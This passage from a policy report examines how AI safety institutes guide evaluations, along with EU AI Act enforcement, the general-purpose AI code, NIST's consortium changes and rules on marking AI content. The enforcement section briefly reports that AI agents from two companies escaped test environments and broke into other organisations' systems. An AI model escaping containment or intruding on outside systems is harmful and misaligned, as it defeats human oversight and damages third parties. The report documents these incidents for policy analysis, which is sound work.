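The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) comes closest to the joint statement. People mostly use AI through products that add their own data, tools and filters to a model, and these additions change how the model fails. For example, a model on its own might make up a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot built on it might make up a refund policy or pay the wrong refund.

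The Singaporean institute advises evaluators to judge the likelihood and impact of each risk before deciding how much to test. It also suggests two ways to set a pass mark when no general standard exists. Evaluators can treat some failures as unacceptable however well the system does otherwise, in which case the developer must fix them and test again. For other failures, they can compare the system with its previous version, a similar product or a person doing the same job. The institute also recommends monitoring the system after release, with rules for when to reassess it.

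This applies the actionable and iterative qualities from 2024. It also applies part of the multistakeholder quality, because the institute wants experts in the relevant field to check the results. The institute's pass marks still need care, because a test with no failures does not prove that failures never happen. If a chatbot gets through 300 independent trials without leaking a customer's data, its true leak rate could still be as high as 1% per trial, since a chatbot with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Comparing each version only with the last one also allows small increases in risk to add up, much as a baseline of models already on the market would have done in the ransomware case.

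The Canadian institute's paper on transparency and reproducibility, *What information should AI evaluators share?* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada), argues for disclosing as much as possible by default. At a minimum, evaluators should report their purpose and methods, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty of the results, and any conflict of interest.

The Canadian institute illustrates why uncertainty matters with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for that score is 74% to 89%, so another model with 87 correct answers may be no better. If the two models were given separate samples of questions, each would need about 600 questions for a four-point gap to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Evaluators can often use fewer by giving both models the same questions and comparing the answers one by one.

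The paper also offers a practical answer to the conflict between letting others repeat a test and keeping dangerous details secret. Evaluators would sort information by audience:

- The public would learn how the evaluators built and checked a sensitive dataset, perhaps with some harmless examples.
- Trusted bodies, such as the Network's members, could receive more sensitive material under controls.
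- The developer might get the full details of a weakness so that it can fix it.

Once ordinary test questions are public, they and their answers can end up in the training data of later models, which inflates those models' scores. The Canadian institute concludes that evaluators have to keep a large proportion of the questions private, although this prevents outsiders from repeating the whole test. It suggests that impartial organisations, including the Network's members, could hold the private questions and run the tests. This would be a useful job for a body with no power over companies, as long as developers agreed to the tests.

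France's institute, INESIA, asked what evaluators should do first when time, money and expertise are short. According to UK AISI, INESIA's answer is that they should establish who will use the result and which results would change that person's next decision. They can then run a light test and look further only if it finds something.

INESIA's advice makes the "actionable" quality from 2024 easier to apply. If a ministry will buy a model whether it scores 70% or 90%, testers should spend their budget on another question. The advice also makes risk tolerance harder to avoid, because nobody can say which result would change a decision without some idea of what risk is acceptable. But a light first test can miss a rare but severe failure, so for dangers such as biological weapons, a reassuring result would be a weak reason to stop testing.

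The EU's AI Office had helped write a paper in *Science* on a related problem, how evaluations can provide meaningful information about risks without an excessive burden. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) notes that deciding how much testing is enough is not straightforward. The Canadian institute lists a post by the AI Office's safety unit in the same series as its own paper, and cites it on which risks or opportunities a test addresses. That topic is close to the question about risk models, but the British summary of the members' papers does not mention the post.

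### Synthetic content at NIST

The US government reorganised its own work on these subjects in the same period. In 2024, NIST set up a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations to support its AI safety institute, and it grew to more than 280 members. On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and gave it six task groups (MeriTalk, 2026). NIST had earlier described the consortium's work as covering five areas, including synthetic content.

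NIST did not match the old areas to the new groups, so the pairs in this table are approximate:

| Area in 2024 | Nearest task groups in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risk management for generative AI | Annotation for AI risks and validity |
| Synthetic content | None |
| Evaluations | Evaluation and measurement methods; draft standards for testing; documentation templates |
| Red-teaming | Partly: bias and limitations of generative AI, which includes vulnerability to attack |
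| Model safety and security | Partly: chemical and biological security, restarted from the old consortium |

Misinformation remains a topic only for the group on bias and limitations, which will look for solutions to it with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. NIST says the aim is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence, so the group's work seems to concern false information that could mislead an analyst, not watermarks, labels or fake videos that reach the public.

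The change of government explains much of this. Slides from NIST (2024) show that the old working groups existed to help carry out President Biden's executive order on AI, which called for work on synthetic content. The renamed consortium follows President Trump's 2025 order and his administration's AI Action Plan, and focuses on measurement, innovation and adoption.

It is harder to say how much research on synthetic content was lost. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. The old group may have done valuable work that wasn't public, or it may have stopped long before May 2026. NIST could also study the subject outside the consortium. Still, less than two years after promoting synthetic content as an international priority in 2024, the United States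 had no group on the subject in its main forum for working with industry.

### A sensible focus or a retreat?

With these changes, the Network arguably settled on work that all its members could agree on and do well. Its institutes employ people who know how to test models, and the 2026 documents give evaluators far more usable guidance than the joint statement did. Adan and colleagues had recommended something close to this before the San Francisco meeting. The narrower subject may have helped keep the United States involved when its government had lost interest in much of the original programme.

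In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026), who heads Partnership on AI, calls the Network one of the most tangible policy innovations to come out of the AI summits. Finlay wants to link its institutes with the UN's scientific panel on AI so that more countries help decide what to measure. This would restore some of the consultation that the consensus left out.

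The less generous view is that the members kept the easier work and abandoned the most important question, how much risk is too much. Their governments had promised in Seoul in 2024 to develop shared risk thresholds. Two years later, an evaluator who follows the Network's guidance perfectly will have a reliable score but no help deciding whether it is alarming.

That criticism is partly unfair, because the Network had never agreed to set an acceptable level of risk. The joint statement left that to each member. The criticism is stronger for synthetic content, because the members had chosen the subject themselves and listed fifteen topics that needed research. Several of those topics were about measurement, and testing whether detectors work in Swahili or whether watermarks survive editing would have fitted the Network's new purpose as well as its old one.

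The more serious loss in risk assessment is the step between a test score and a decision, which is estimating how much harm a model with that score is likely to cause. The members excluded the interpretation of results from their guidance. Ten institutes could work on that estimate together without first agreeing on how much risk to accept.

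## Which members turned the same ideas into rules or national programmes?

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that release the most advanced AI models there to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from things like cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control over AI. The Act also requires companies to mark AI-generated content, and since December 2026 it has banned AI systems that produce abusive imagery. Canada has mostly funded research instead. Little of this has a documented link to the Network, and without one, a similar rule can't be attributed to the Network's work.

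### The EU's code for the most advanced models

The Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains how companies can meet the duty on systemic risk. The European Commission released the code on 10 July 2025. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the independent experts who led the drafting wrote that the Commission had appointed them nine months earlier. Their work therefore began around October 2024, before the Network's members endorsed the joint statement.

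The EU's AI Office was involved in both the chapter and the joint statement, and ideas may well have passed between them. But none of the chapter's ten commitments refers to the statement, so the chapter is a parallel development.

The code mentions the Network once, as an example of a source of risk information. Companies that sign the code promise to consider such information from the AI Office, its scientific panel, and other initiatives, such as the Network, that the office has endorsed for this purpose. The Network's findings could therefore affect which risks companies look for, but only if the AI Office endorses it for that role, and it is not clear that the office ever has.

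Suppose the developer in the ransomware illustration, whose coding model might help novices attack hospitals, signs the code. Before releasing the model, it would have to:

1. Identify the risks. The developer lists the systemic risks that the model could pose and writes scenarios for each, such as a novice locking a hospital's patient records.
2. Analyse them. It tests the model, gathers other evidence such as past incidents and expert opinion, and works out how the harm would come about. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is.
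3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable. It compares the results with risk tiers that it has defined in advance, mainly by what a model can do, and allows a safety margin.
4. Reduce any unacceptable risk. It holds the model back or restricts it, adds safeguards, and starts again from the first step.
5. Report to the AI Office. It explains why it considers the risks acceptable and supplies all the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation.

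The safety margin allows for errors, such as tests that underestimate a model's abilities. If the developer sets a tier at 30% on a set of hacking tasks, and outside testers usually get scores about 5 points higher than its staff do, the developer should treat a score of 26% from its own staff as reaching the tier.

The table compares the chapter with the six qualities in the joint statement:

| Quality in the joint statement | What companies promise under the code |
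|---|---|
| Actionable | To set measurable risk tiers and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable |
| Transparent | To give the AI Office full reports, and publish summaries where these help to assess or reduce a risk |
| Comprehensive | To combine tests with other evidence, risk models and monitoring |
| Multistakeholder | To give independent evaluators access after release; consulting affected people is optional |
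| Iterative | To reassess during development, after major changes or incidents, and usually every six months for their most capable models |
| Reproducible | To record how they ran each evaluation and supply samples of the results |

The biggest difference is in the first row. A company that signs the code promises to set its limits and to stop if the model exceeds them, neither of which the joint statement requires.

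However, each company chooses its own limits, and the code does not contain the shared thresholds that governments had promised to work on in Seoul. Two companies could accept very different levels of risk, as long as each justified its choice to the AI Office. Their estimates may also be impossible to compare, because one can report a "moderate" risk while another gives ranges for the probability and for the damage in euros.

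The code does not require a company to protect a model from theft if a more capable one is already free to download. This makes sense for any single model, since a thief would gain little. But each time someone releases a more capable open model, the exemption covers more of the weaker closed ones. The choice of baseline in the ransomware case raises a similar problem.

According to the European Commission, most of the relevant companies have signed. Signing does not prove that a company complies with the AI Act, and companies that have not signed must still comply and show it in another way.

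### What the Commission has enforced

For the first year, the Commission could discuss these duties with companies, but it could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), its main enforcement powers are to demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2026).

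The European Commission first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act in late August. It sent requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Some of the questions were about copyright and training data. Others were about safety, security, independent testing and how companies monitor models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission can fine a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

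On 6 November, the European Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. During the summer, AI agents from both companies had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Portuguese journalists that the companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires. She said the Commission still did not have a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that companies sometimes seem not to know what their own agents are doing (Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*).

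That is a serious problem for the code, because it relies on companies to notice incidents. Signatories promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, but the deadline starts only when they learn that their model was involved.

The Act may not cover all of these incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about its scope. The Act does not apply to testing before a model goes on the market, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company whose unreleased model escaped during a test could therefore argue that the Act did not apply, even if the company had promised under the code to manage risks throughout development.

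The Commission also has few staff for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the policy group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030.

In November, Virkkunen said that investigations were possible but that information requests always come first. Later that month, Pour Demain and others published an open letter (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*) urging EU leaders to go beyond information requests and, where necessary, evaluate models, remove them from the market and fine companies. The signatories also want the EU to be able to check companies' claims itself, because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare.

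### The duty to mark AI-generated content

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers many of the same topics as the Network's agenda on synthetic content. The EU adopted the Act in mid-2024, before the members had outlined the agenda, so Article 50 did not derive from it.

The article gives different duties to the company that provides an AI system and the organisation that uses it. Suppose a charity makes a realistic campaign video with a commercial AI generator. The company behind the generator must ensure that the video has a mark that software can detect, and the charity must tell viewers that the video is a deepfake.

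If the charity also publishes an AI-written article on a matter of public interest, it must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the article and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Compliance Hub explains that obviously artistic or satirical work needs only a disclosure that does not spoil the work.

These duties began on 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The law firm Cobalt adds that nobody has to mark content already in circulation before August, although the Commission recommends doing so where technically feasible.

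The Commission published a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling on 10 June 2026. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) notes that independent experts drafted this code as well. More than 180 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026). The number of signatories does not show how much of the synthetic content online comes from their systems.

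A legal duty to mark can help with a problem that better watermarks cannot solve, which is that many companies may never add one. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 items online are synthetic. If none has a mark, any given item has a 10% chance of being synthetic. The chance changes as more of the synthetic items have marks that survive:

| Synthetic items with a surviving mark | Unmarked items | Synthetic items among them | Chance that an unmarked item is synthetic |
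|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 600 | 9,400 | 400 | 4.3% |
| 950 | 9,050 | 50 | 0.6% |

With 600 surviving marks, the absence of a mark is only weak evidence that content is not AI-generated. It becomes useful evidence in the last row, which assumes that nearly every provider complies and nearly every mark survives. The EU can fine a provider that does not mark its output, but it cannot make a text watermark survive translation, and people who run open models on their own computers can often skip the marking.

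Early evidence on visible labels is not encouraging. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected their sample a few weeks after the duty began, and only about a third of the deepfakes they identified had an AI label. Some of those posts may have come from people outside the EU, and the labelling systems were new, so repeating the study in 2027 would be a fairer test.

### The ban on AI-generated abuse

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned companies from offering, and anyone from using, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). It applies to "nudification" apps, which digitally undress people in photographs, and also affects general image generators. Providers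 must build in adequate technical safeguards or stay off the EU market (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

Lawmakers can deal with consent in a way that engineers cannot, because a court can hear evidence from the person depicted.

Regulators' main difficulty will be deciding which safeguards are adequate. No known safeguard stops every attempt, so they need a standard for how often one may fail. They could use Creţu and colleagues' measure, the number of attempts an attacker needs, although a threshold that suits a hosted service would be of little use for a model that people can run at home. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

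The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum for failing to mark content. National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement. On the first day, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act, a separate law, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

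The ban has no documented connection with the Network. It followed the scandal over images from Grok, which led the Commission to open an investigation in January 2026. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the ban, says he wanted to ban the technology itself instead of reprimanding platforms (Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026)). The law professor Philipp Hacker expects the ban to make such images harder to produce and to push large companies towards better safeguards. The ban will be harder to enforce against services hosted outside the EU.

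### Canada's research programme

The link to the Network is clearer in Canada, which led the agenda with Australia. On its website, the Canadian AI Safety Institute includes synthetic content among the risks it works on, names the Network as a research partner, and lists the agenda as part of its international work. It funds outside researchers through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation.

The federal government gave CIFAR C$27 million for this programme, which covers AI safety in general. In January 2025, CIFAR invited applications for up to six one-year projects, worth up to C$100,000 each, on subjects that included identifying AI-generated content. It also planned larger grants of up to C$700,000 over two or three years, according to *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech's risks* (Hemmadi, 2025). One of the larger grants went to the project on synthetic evidence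 in courts, which may not have produced its main results yet.

Even here, the agenda does not seem to have determined what the researchers studied. Nicholas Papernot, one of the programme's directors, told Hemmadi that it would try to answer questions from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review the British government had commissioned. The programme also opened six months before the Network published its full agenda. Canada probably funded this research and promoted the agenda for the same reasons, but the institute's website shows no closer connection between them.

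In 2026, the Canadian government went further with its national strategy, "AI for All". It promised C$50 million to expand the institute and planned work on watermarking, so that people can tell when content comes from AI. Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* describes the watermarking work as a plan and gives no deadline or technical standard. The article does not mention the Network, so this plan, too, is a parallel to the Network's work rather than a documented result of it. The plan does not require companies to mark AI output, whereas the EU requires providers to do so.

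### What laws add, and where they stop

The EU's AI Office can now demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses, whereas the Network could only make requests. The EU has also assigned the tasks that the joint statement left open, by having the company assess the risk and the AI Office check the assessment.

But these powers apply only within the EU's market, and synthetic content crosses its borders freely. A video that a generator in France marks correctly may lose its mark in an app elsewhere, so countries would still have to agree on which marks software should preserve and read.

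National laws can also keep information from other members. Companies give the AI Office detailed reports on their models, but the office must keep much of this material confidential, so the Canadian institute has no automatic right to see a report on a model that Canadians use every day. Companies may even withhold parts of a report from the AI Office if national security laws that apply to them require it, which could affect American companies in particular.

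European rules may still influence practice elsewhere, because a company that sells one model worldwide has good reason to assess it only once. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the code's Safety and Security chapter might indicate the norms that will shape expectations globally. A company that has written a report for the EU could give a version of it to institutes elsewhere with little extra work, but the code would not require it to do so.

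The Commission recognises that its own rules are not enough. Virkkunen has said that incidents like the summer's attacks often cross borders, and that the EU is seeking global rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Uuk's summary of her remarks does not mention the Network. Global rules could take years to agree, but the Network's members could start with a common format for companies' risk reports. In February 2026, they listed the flexibility of report templates among their open questions.
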